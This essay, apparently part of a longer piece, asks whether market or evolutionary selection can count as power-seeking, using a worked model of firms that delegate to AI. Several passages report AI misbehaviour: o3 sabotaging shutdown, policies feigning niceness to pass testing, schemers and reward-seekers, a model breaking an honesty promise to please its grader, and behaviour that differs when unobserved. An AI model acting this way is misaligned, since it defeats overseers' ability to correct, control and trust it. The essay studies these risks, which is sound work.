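# Whether an impersonal selection process can count as power-seeking

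## The question and a worked example

In writing on AI risk, power-seeking usually means something an individual agent does. An agent is a system that acts based on what its actions would bring about. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and the usual example is control over resources and decisions. A power-seeking AI, in this sense, actively tries to get and keep such control.

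Control can also move without anyone trying to get it. In a market, capital moves toward the kinds of firm that earn more. In nature, food and territory go to the kinds of organism that leave more descendants. Both are selection processes, in which some variants persist or multiply more than others because of their traits, and those traits carry over. The question is whether such a process, or what it produces, counts as "power-seeking". Some writers reserve the term for agents with aims, some treat the selection process itself as an agent, some go by behaviour and ignore motive, and some prefer a different word.

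In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state "without any coordinated power-seeking". One part of their argument is about companies. They expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at deciding how to invest, manage supply chains and allocate resources. A company that insists on strict human oversight then falls behind one that doesn't, and may become unable to compete. If this happens across an economy, AI systems end up with authority even though each company was only trying to keep up.

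### Firms that hand over their decisions

In a simplified version of that story, firms differ in only one respect. Some let AI systems decide what to invest in, whom to hire and which suppliers to use, while the rest leave those decisions to human managers. The delegating firms start with 1% of all capital, and their capital grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the other firms'. No firm, manager or AI system wants control for its own sake. Managers do want profit, which buys control over resources, but nobody is trying to bring about an economy in which AI systems make the decisions.

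The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* is messier because Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion. That could easily be ordinary power-seeking, which would confuse the question, so nobody lobbies in this example.

Call the delegating firms' capital A and the other firms' capital B. Suppose B grows at some rate g, so that A grows at g + s, where s is the advantage of 0.05 a year. The delegating firms' share is x = A/(A + B). The economy as a whole grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by share, which comes to g + sx. A group's share grows at the group's own rate minus that average, and here the difference is (g + s) − (g + sx) = s(1 − x). This is a proportional rate, so multiplying by x gives the change in the share itself:

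dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)

This is a simple case of the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to track how a strategy's share of a population changes when its success differs from the average. The background rate g cancels out, so the result is the same whether the economy is booming or shrinking.

The quickest way to solve the equation is through the odds, x/(1 − x), which is just A divided by B. Since A grows faster than B by s, the ratio grows as e^(st). The delegating firms start with 1% against 99%, so

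x/(1 − x) = (1/99)·e^(0.05t)

They hold half the capital when the odds reach 1, which takes ln(99)/0.05, or about 92 years. They hold 90% when the odds reach 9, which takes ln(891)/0.05, or about 136 years.

| Delegating firms' share of capital | Odds | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 | 0 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 48 |
| 50% | 1 | 92 |
| 90% | 9 | 136 |
| 99% | 99 | 184 |

The share grows slowly at first, rising by about a twentieth of a percentage point in the first year and reaching only about 4% after thirty years. It rises fastest at the halfway mark, at 1.25 points a year. The time it takes to reach half is inversely proportional to the advantage. With an advantage of 1 point instead of 5, it takes about 460 years, and with 10 points, about 46.

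Nobody has to get poorer for this to happen. If the human-run firms grow at 2% a year, their capital grows more than sixfold over the 92 years in which their share of the total falls from 99% to half. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a similar situation, in which people stay wealthy in absolute terms while their say over the economy shrinks. They point out that growth could hide the shift.

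The numbers in the example are invented, but firms do hand some decisions to AI agents, which are AI software that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's news report on the findings, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 2% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents that start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement, while 46% had agents that act within predefined rules. The 2% is a share of responding firms, so it is not comparable with the 1% of capital in the example, and it does not measure whether those firms grow faster.

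### Why this counts as selection

The usual statement of what selection requires comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives two versions, from 1970 and 1978, which differ in detail but share three conditions: individuals must differ (variation), some variants must survive or reproduce more than others (differential success), and offspring must resemble their parents in the relevant respect (inheritance). Biologists and philosophers sometimes use "selection" for differential success alone and sometimes for the whole cycle. The whole cycle matters here because without inheritance an advantage need not build up.

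Economists had applied the idea to markets well before Lewontin wrote. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, addressed a problem with the standard assumption that firms maximise profit. Under uncertainty each action has a spread of possible results, and the spreads for different actions overlap, so no one can follow the instruction "choose the action with the highest profit". Alchian argued instead that firms that realise positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning or motives. The profits need not be the highest possible. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a slow race.

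He illustrated this with travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight when they were lucky. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed course. Similarly, plants can grow on the sunny side of a building without wanting the sun, because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster.

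Alchian's closest case to the delegating firms is about wages. Suppose real wages rise and every businessman truthfully says that he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that already use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour even though no firm has changed its methods. An economist who only interviewed the businessmen would miss this shift. Similarly, an economist who interviewed every manager in the delegating economy would find no plan to put AI in charge.

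The example starts with variation, because some firms delegate and others don't. Differential success works partly through reinvestment. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) explains that a firm that funds its operations from retained earnings can expand when it does well, while a firm that keeps losing money eventually runs out. Outside investors can add to the effect by refusing capital to unsuccessful firms. A difference in growth rates is enough for the arithmetic above, but bankruptcy, the extreme case, speeds up selection by removing some of the slower firms entirely.

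Practices are inherited both within a firm and between firms. A firm that delegates this year will usually keep delegating next year, with more capital behind the practice. Firms also copy each other. Alchian thought that when uncertainty keeps managers from working out the best policy, they naturally copy what successful firms have in common, and that this is how conventional markups and standard accounting ratios spread. He proposed imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

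Suppose human-run firms also copy the delegating firms, switching at a rate proportional to how common delegation already is, so that a fraction mx of their capital changes over each year. This adds m·x(1 − x) to the equation, and the share follows the same curve with s + m in place of s. If m is also 0.05, the delegating firms reach a half share in about 46 years instead of 92.

### Where the analogy with biology is loose

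Firms don't have offspring the way wolves do. In the example, an existing firm's capital grows, and a firm can double in size without producing a second firm. This difference seems fairly harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recent restatement of Lewontin's principles that drops reproduction, and philosophers have also found populations that evolve without meeting his conditions.

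Foresight is a bigger difference, because managers watch their rivals for things to copy and some innovate on purpose, which genes can't do. Alchian left motivation out of his extreme model to isolate the effect of survival, then added imitation and trial and error back in. He denied claiming that purposive behaviour does not exist. Market selection therefore involves a lot of human intention, and one could object that this makes it not really impersonal. But the intentions in the example are about profit. A manager who copies a rival's AI system because the rival is making money has no view on who should control the economy in a century.

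Inheritance can also fail when the parents with many offspring are not the ones whose offspring take after them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Samir Okasha's point that a trait may then not spread, even if it goes with having more offspring and parents generally resemble their offspring in it. In a market, delegating firms might grow faster on average and mostly keep delegating, but the ones that grow large might hand decisions back to human managers while the ones that keep delegating stay small. AI systems might then control no more capital than before. The worked example rules this out by assuming that the fast-growing capital stays under AI control.

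The constant 5-point advantage is the assumption most likely to fail. Blume and Easley describe how economists tried to prove that markets eliminate every firm that doesn't maximise profit, and found results that held only under certain conditions. With fixed prices and a technology open to all firms, one kind of firm is always the fittest and ends up dominating. When prices respond to what firms do, a firm's relative profitability depends on how much capital the other kinds of firm hold. The process may then never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

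For the delegating firms, this means s may change as x changes. Perhaps AI-run firms do well while they are rare, then start bidding against each other for the same suppliers and investments. If their advantage falls steadily from 5 points at the start to nothing at a 60% share, their share stops growing there. Genes that spread when rare and stop spreading when common follow the same pattern. The figures of 92 and 136 years therefore assume the advantage lasts, and are not forecasts.

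A long run of success may not come from a lasting advantage. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping once the players are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Someone who met only those players might look for a trait that explained why they had lasted so long. In the worked example, the advantage comes from delegation by stipulation, but in a real economy somebody would have to show that it did, and whether control itself contributed to the success would be a further question.

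### Process, products and outcome

Calling the delegating economy power-seeking could describe the process, its products or the outcome. The process is the competition in which firms earn, reinvest, copy one another and go bankrupt. Its products are the things it favours, which could be the delegating firms, the AI systems inside them, or the practice of delegation. The outcome is that AI systems end up making the decisions over most capital.

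These can easily occur separately. Suppose the faster-growing firms were the ones that let staff work from home. The equation and the 92 years would be the same, but hardly anyone would be tempted to talk about power-seeking. So the temptation must have something to do with what the process favours, rather than its shape. If a government ordered every firm to hand its decisions to AI systems tomorrow, the outcome would be much the same without any selection. And if one AI system in one delegating firm secretly wanted control, it would be power-seeking on anyone's account, even if it never managed to shift the curve.

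Ordinary economic language makes the distinction easy to miss. Alchian describes the economic system as a mechanism that "chooses" among the actions firms try, although his argument requires only that some firms survive and others don't. Kulveit and colleagues avoid the opposite mistake, which is to assume that an outcome nobody sought is nothing to worry about. They consider the outcome potentially catastrophic, even though the route they describe requires no coordinated power-seeking. Because their claim is only about coordinated power-seeking, it leaves open whether uncoordinated power-seeking occurs along the way and whether the competitive process could itself count as a seeker.

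The term "power-seeking" is hard to apply to this example for two reasons. Someone or something has to hold power, and a rising share of capital does not show whether the firms, their AI systems, their owners or nobody in particular has become more powerful. "Seeking" also normally implies an aim, and nothing in the example aims at control.

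## The view that power-seeking needs an agent with aims

One response to the delegating economy is to take the word "seeking" literally and conclude that power moves there without anyone seeking it. The fullest support for this view comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), although it is about dangerous AI systems and not markets. Carlsmith wanted to describe the kind of AI failure that could permanently disempower humanity, and he needed a term to distinguish it from ordinary accidents.

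### What Carlsmith means by power-seeking

He uses the term "misaligned power-seeking" for an AI system's "active efforts" to get or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. The mention of designers only separates unwanted power-seeking from power-seeking that somebody asked for. "Active efforts" matters more here because it separates seeking power from having it or gaining it without trying.

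Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but because its objectives are flawed, it supplies only one during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but Carlsmith doesn't call it power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out how to supply that town better, or resisted when people tried to take the grid away from it.

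He expects such efforts from systems that meet two conditions. The first, agentic planning, is making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The second, strategic awareness, is having a model good enough to show the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

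A later essay, Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), is stricter. He assumes that an AI counts as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. A manager in the delegating economy who delegates for profit would fail a test like this, even if she knew that AI systems would end up in charge.

Carlsmith counts money among the resources that help with almost any objective, so someone who holds his view can say that managers who pursue profit seek power for their firms, though not for AI systems.

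### Fires, fallout and pathogens

Carlsmith does not count thermostats, forest fires or balls rolling down hills as agentic planners. The forest fire is the hardest to exclude, and he notes that it meets many proposed definitions of agency. A fire brings about the same kind of outcome from many starting points, and it gets past some obstacles, as when wind carries embers across a road. But it doesn't use a model of the world to choose a route, so it will never leave a nearby bush unburnt to reach a bigger forest later.

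Carlsmith also considers radioactive contamination, which people may struggle to contain or remove even though it makes no effort to spread. He writes that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy because they are optimised for copying themselves. He excludes them too, saying they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

Of the things this view excludes, pathogens are the most relevant here because natural selection shapes them. Bacteria that survive an antibiotic leave more descendants, so a population can become resistant as if it had learned to defend itself. If this doesn't count as trying to resist treatment, then a group of firms doesn't count as trying to gain control merely because it grows faster than its rivals.

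### Why the argument runs through planning

Carlsmith expects planners in particular to seek power because of instrumental convergence, an idea developed by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Whether an agent wants to cure a disease or make paperclips, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its goals intact and has more money and computing power. So we can predict that an agent will pursue these things even if we don't know its final goal.

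On this view, an agent can seek power only if it can recognise that power is useful and act on that. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might keep the house warm more reliably if it controlled the gas supply. But nothing in the thermostat represents that fact, so the fact can't affect what it does.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to express the idea. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and at each choice it takes the branch with the highest expected utility. To model ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with random goals is more likely than not to pursue it.

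Suppose one branch leads only to outcome a, while another lets the agent choose later between b and c. Ignoring ties, each outcome has a one in three chance of being the agent's favourite. The agent takes the second branch whenever its favourite is b or c, which is two times in three. If the second branch kept 99 outcomes open instead of two, the agent would take it 99 times in 100.

Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank the options in every choice an agent might face, so the idea of convergent goals sometimes predicts nothing unless we know more about what the agent wants. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power.

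The growth equation for the delegating firms contains no choice of this kind. The change in their share depends on its present size and their present advantage, not on what anyone could do with control later. Suppose delegation lowered a firm's growth by one percentage point a year for ten years and then gave it control of its whole industry. A planner might accept the slower growth, but market selection would shrink the delegating firms' share for those ten years unless investors looked ahead and kept them funded.

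In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith said his earlier treatment of instrumental convergence was too vague. An agent can have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. He gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of success. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how content she is with her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. These questions can also be asked about an AI agent, but it is hard to see how they would apply to a market, which doesn't obviously mind whether it fails.

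### Why he singles out seekers

Carlsmith's practical reason for the distinction is that seekers resist correction. An AI system that doesn't seek power can still do great harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people step in. He therefore finds it much harder to imagine people failing to notice and contain the problem before it threatened humanity as a whole. A seeker, by contrast, has reason to hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere or mislead the people investigating it.

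There is some evidence that existing AI systems resist being shut down. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites Palisade Research's finding that OpenAI's o3 model tried to sabotage attempts to shut it down, sometimes even after being explicitly told to allow shutdown. 80,000 Hours describes this and similar incidents as relatively minor.

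This is a good reason to treat power-seekers as a special danger, but a weaker one for relaxing about everything else. Something can be hard to reverse because everyone depends on it, even if nothing is defending it.

### Looking for agents inside the process

Someone who denies that the market seeks power can still ask whether anything within it does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups are agents in their own right. On List's account, an agent needs representations of how things are, preferences about how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A corporation can plausibly meet these conditions. It has accounts and forecasts, targets, and a board that uses them to make decisions, some of which may match no individual member's wishes. A state can meet them in a similar way.

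Carlsmith classes corporations and nations as "human" when he discusses non-human agents, since people make up a central part of them. He adds that they can still do harm, but that human abilities and values limit them in ways that wouldn't apply to a fully non-human corporation. His classification would be harder to apply to the delegating firms, because they keep handing decisions to machines.

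He also describes how a company could automate its chief executive's strategic planning using several AI systems, none of which is an agentic planner. One predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another generates plans, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks it into tasks. No single system is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they plan how to do so. So a firm could seek power even if none of its managers or AI systems did, though the competition between firms would still have no plan.

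### Seekers that selection produces

Selection could also produce power-seekers, or promote ones that already exist. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) worries about patterns that try to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern appears, it tends to gain influence unless competition or deliberate suppression stops it.

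In machine learning, developers search through a huge number of possible policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keep those that score well. Christiano points out that a policy that wants influence and understands its situation will score well, because scoring well is how it gets influence. Testing may not remove such a policy, because if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that wants responsibility.

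Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Many goals lead to influence-seeking, and only a narrow range of goals would match what the developers intended. But training changes policies gradually, so it might produce one that roughly does the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. He thinks the same worry applies to an economy of interacting agents that improves by trial and error. That makes it relevant to the delegating firms, because a market that begins with no one seeking AI control could come to favour AI systems that do seek it.

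Human evolution is the best-known precedent. Carlsmith quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that natural selection optimised so hard for reproduction that it eventually produced organisms that reason explicitly about consequences. But people mostly don't aim to spread their genes, and they use birth control. They want things like sex, safety and status, which went along with reproduction in the past.

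Carlsmith also describes a computer simulation by Ackley and Littman in which trees offered shelter from predators. The simulated creatures evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave the trees. The products of a selection process can therefore want something other than what the process selected for, and a planner can seek power even if selection never directly favoured power-seeking.

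Recent work on AI training tries to say which motivations selection should favour. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the principle that a pattern of thinking gains influence when it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. In their simplified model of training, three kinds of motivation do equally well:

- "Fitness-seekers" pursue reward, or something else closely tied to being selected.
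- "Schemers" have some long-term goal and want to be selected because it would give them the power to achieve it.
- "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower drives and habits that happen to add up to high-scoring behaviour, and some of them pursue no long-term goal at all.

Whether training produces a power-seeker therefore depends on selection pressure and on other influences, such as what the model learned before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and how simple each motivation is to represent. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that models that behave identically in training can behave very differently in use, depending on their motives.

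Researchers can sometimes tell these motives apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that may have learned to please the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a model that reliably gets high reward without representing the grader doesn't qualify.

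To measure this, they took saved versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of the grader's preferences, then compared what the copies did. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so more training made the model much more responsive to its beliefs about the grader.

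Seeking reward differs from seeking power, although a model might want reward to gain future influence, and this measure doesn't distinguish the two. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a process that reinforces whatever scores well can produce systems that seek something, in a demanding sense of "seek". *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports a related effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies differences between how a model behaves with and without oversight.

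A similar test would show that the managers in the delegating economy aren't seeking power. Suppose half of them believed that delegation would put AI systems in charge of the economy and half believed that it wouldn't, but all expected the same profit. They would all delegate just as much as before. It might be harder to show that the AI systems inside their firms aren't seeking power, since Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions for it.

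### A hard case: hide-and-seek

This view's implications are less clear for a simple system that learns to take control of useful objects. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained AI agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers scored the reverse. An agent could lock an object in place, and only its own team could then unlock it. The scoring did not reward agents for touching the objects.

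At first the hiders just ran and the searchers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the searchers learned to climb in using ramps. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. The researchers expected no further strategies. But by 380 million games, the searchers had found that they could climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box they weren't using.

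Carlsmith cites these agents as an early example of AI systems "discovering" that resources are useful, though he says it isn't clear how much planning to credit them with. A neural network turned what each agent saw and remembered into its next move, without a separate procedure for searching through possible futures. This design doesn't settle whether the agents planned, because Carlsmith doesn't require planning to use any particular procedure.

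Baker and colleagues also gave trained agents five new tasks to see whether their skills carried over. The agents did slightly better than the comparison agents on three, including one that required them to lock boxes in a hidden order. On a task that involved building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had built shelters over millions of games. This suggests that their skill was specific to the game and didn't depend on a general understanding of what shelters do. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers reset part of the network before each task, and they think the agents may have had the skills in a form that was hard to reuse.

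The agents know nothing beyond the arena, so they lack strategic awareness. It is harder to say whether they sought control of the ramps. If locking ramps was only a habit learned in training, then the strategy came from the training process, and the hiders may not have understood why ramps matter, much as squirrels bury nuts for a winter they may not foresee. But the hiders did take control of resources, which helped them win, and many people would call that seeking control without asking how the network worked.

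### Whether planning draws a principled line

The hide-and-seek agents are hard to classify partly because planning comes in degrees, as Carlsmith accepts. Pulling your hand off a hot stove is a reflex and arranging a trip is a plan, but all complex thinking consists of many simpler steps, and he doesn't claim there is a sharp boundary between reflexes and plans. He lists confusion about such concepts among the most likely ways his argument could be misleading.

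He also sketches an argument for expecting power-seeking that doesn't mention planning. If a system has produced a certain outcome across many complex situations, we might expect it to do so in a new one, and if power would help there, we might expect it to seek power. He finds this less convincing than the version with planning, because the system's past record could equally be evidence that it gets results without seeking power.

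The main defense of the planning requirement is that it supports predictions a looser notion doesn't. If a system plans, and can work out from its model that power would serve its objectives in a new situation, then by default we should expect it to seek power there, even if it has never done so before. Suppose someone added a button to the hide-and-seek arena, and the hiders could learn by watching another game that it froze the searching team. Hiders that planned should go for the button at the first opportunity, whereas hiders that ran on habit would first need to press it by accident in many games.

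Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar test for AI models, in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that wants only reward will take the offer, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the behaviour away. A model that wants lasting influence may have looked the same until then, but it will refuse the offer so as not to expose itself.

Suppose the government in the delegating economy announces a cap on AI-controlled capital that takes effect in ten years. An agent that wanted AI control would start preparing now, perhaps by moving assets abroad or disguising who makes the decisions. The managers might do some of this to protect their profits, but they would put humans back in charge if that were more profitable. The competition between them would continue unchanged until the cap changed which firms grew fastest.

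These predictions justify putting planners in their own category, but they don't show that the category must be called "power-seeking". Processes without plans can be predictable too. The growth equation, for example, has no term for anyone's aims, yet it forecasts the delegating firms' share decades ahead. Carlsmith's standard also allows more than his list of exclusions suggests, because a system counts as a planner if its behaviour is close enough to planning to justify the same predictions, whatever its internal workings. Many interacting parts that don't plan can together form a planner. Forest fires fail this test because of how they behave, so a selection process that behaved more like a planner could pass it.

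## The view that a selection process can itself be treated as an agent

Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if its behaviour supports the same predictions that planning would. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that supporting such predictions is all there is to having beliefs and desires. He also applied this approach to natural selection. If he is right on both points, a market might have aims even though it has no mind, and one of those aims might be control.

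### Dennett's three stances

Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, you ignore those details and assume the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

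Taking the intentional stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then you predict that it will do whatever best satisfies those wants, given those beliefs.

Treating something as an agent works on people almost all the time, and it also works on chess computers, clams and, in a small way, thermostats. Dennett recommends that gardeners in places with late spring storms plant apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once explained to him that lightning always "wants" the best path to the ground, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better path.

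In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a true believer, and a thermostat differs from a person only in degree, though enormously. Many people would say that only some of the things we describe this way really have beliefs, and that talk of belief in the other cases is a figure of speech. Dennett thinks nobody could draw that line except by decree.

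Dennett says that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact, so beliefs are not a matter of taste. He imagines Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street by tracking particles. They can foresee every movement of a broker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But if they don't notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern.

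The stance is also justified only if it improves our predictions. You could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and the lectern would do exactly what you predict. But you already knew it would stay put, and you chose the belief and the desire to match.

### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett's extension to natural selection starts from cases where there is a good reason for a behaviour but nobody has that reason. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, quotes Dennett's example of ground-nesting birds that pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near. The reasoning behind the trick is quite elaborate. The predator will find the chicks unless something distracts it, it will chase the parent if it expects to catch her, and it will expect to catch her if she seems unable to fly.

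Presumably neither the bird nor her ancestors thought any of this, yet the trick evolved because it fools predators. Dennett asks who recognised the reason, if the birds didn't, and answers: "Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." He calls such reasons free-floating rationales.

In markets, too, practices often spread for reasons that the people adopting them don't know. Suppose firms that delegate to AI systems grow faster because those systems notice falling demand a week before a human manager would. A manager who copies a successful rival may not know that this is why delegation works, but it is still the reason the practice spreads.

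There is a good argument that the market seeks control. Suppose a government bans AI systems from approving loans. Without knowing anything about a particular bank, you could predict that some banks will keep a loan officer who approves whatever the system recommends. If the government bans that too, some lending may move to companies the rule doesn't cover. You would make these predictions by treating the market as an opponent that wants AI systems to make the decisions and looks for ways to make that happen.

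Like the Martians, someone who followed every manager's keystrokes could miss that another bank would have found the loophole if this one hadn't. It also wouldn't matter that the market contains no representation of its goal, because Dennett grants a thing beliefs when the intentional stance works on it, and only then interprets some of its inner states as representations.

### Agents as short descriptions

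The argument depends on how well the intentional stance predicts behaviour compared with other methods. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, by giving a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by giving a goal that its outputs serve.

The observer starts with even odds between the two and watches what the system does. Let M_d be the probability that the device descriptions, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour, and let M_g be the probability that the agent descriptions gave to it. Bayes' rule then gives

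P(agent | behaviour) = M_g/(M_g + M_d)

A description that makes the behaviour more probable also lets you record it in fewer symbols. So the calculation compares how well a rule and a goal each compress the behaviour.

A falling stone is a device by this standard. You could say it wants to reach the ground, but you would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do that directly. A thermostat is borderline, since "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". The neural network that picks moves for AlphaGo is a clear agent, even when it runs without searching through future moves, because its goal of winning at Go is much shorter to describe than the huge list of numbers that makes up the rule it follows.

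Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with some chance of a mistake at each step. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so lower is better.

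| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle's straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by about 940 to 1. Even its clumsy trip to the blue balloon counts as an agent's, because it would be hard to reach that balloon at all by following a simple rule. A short rule is enough to describe wall-following, even though the triangle looks as if it wants to avoid walls.

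The delegating economy resembles the stone. The growth equation gives the whole curve from a starting share of 1% and an advantage of 5 points. "The market wants AI systems in charge" predicts the direction of change, but not that the share takes 92 years to reach half. An agent that wanted this and could move capital freely would hand everything over in the first year, but the share rises by only about 0.05 percentage points that year. To get the timing right, you would have to add that capital can move only as fast as the difference in growth rates allows. The description would then contain the growth equation plus a goal, making it longer than the equation alone.

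A real economy has no such simple equation, so it might be more like AlphaGo, which has a very complicated mechanism and a fairly simple goal. But the goal that most compactly describes how capital moves would probably be something like high returns, with AI control following only where it is profitable.

Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's background knowledge and on which descriptions the observer considers. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, instead offers a causal test, which the paper describes as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it.

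### The process or its products

In the banking example, managers found the loopholes, and managers do have beliefs and desires. This suggests that the predictions came from treating the managers as agents, even though they were credited to treating the market as one. Samir Okasha draws a similar distinction for biology in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Type 1 thinking treats the things that evolve, usually organisms, as agents with goals. Type 2 thinking treats natural selection itself as an agent.

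Okasha thinks type 1, which treats an evolved organism as an agent, is often justified. Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* gives the example of a cactus whose spines protect it from animals that would eat it. Biologists can treat the cactus as if it wanted to survive and had grown spines as a strategy, although it has no psychology.

Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose. It requires that the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Some plants fail this condition because genes in their mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply energy) can make them unable to produce pollen. This helps those genes spread, since mitochondria pass to the next generation through the seed. This male sterility makes sense as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

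Wilson objects that unity is a matter of degree. People have conflicting motives and we still treat them as agents, so one could also treat the plant as an agent despite its conflict with its mitochondria. That seems right, so the unity condition can't settle every case. But it still counts heavily against treating a population of competing firms as one agent. Competing firms gain from each other's bankruptcy, whereas a firm's departments, even when they quarrel, share accounts and a board and usually all lose if the firm goes bankrupt.

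The biologist Gardner (2019) is much friendlier to talk of agents but reaches a similar result. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, he says that biologists should judge the concept by whether it helps them make testable predictions. He points out that all models contain falsehoods, and that nobody minds when a model of a rabbit population includes fractions of a rabbit. People are also very good at solving problems about agents with goals, so they may notice effects that they would miss in equations about gene frequencies. But Gardner counts a social group as an agent only when selection within the group is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones. In the delegating economy, the only selection is between firms.

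Okasha worries that type 2 gives people a false picture of evolution. Veit (2021) explains in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that the phrase "Mother Nature" makes selection sound like a directed process that leads to ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. Veit agrees that type 2 probably does more harm than good, but notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

### Whether talk of agents misleads

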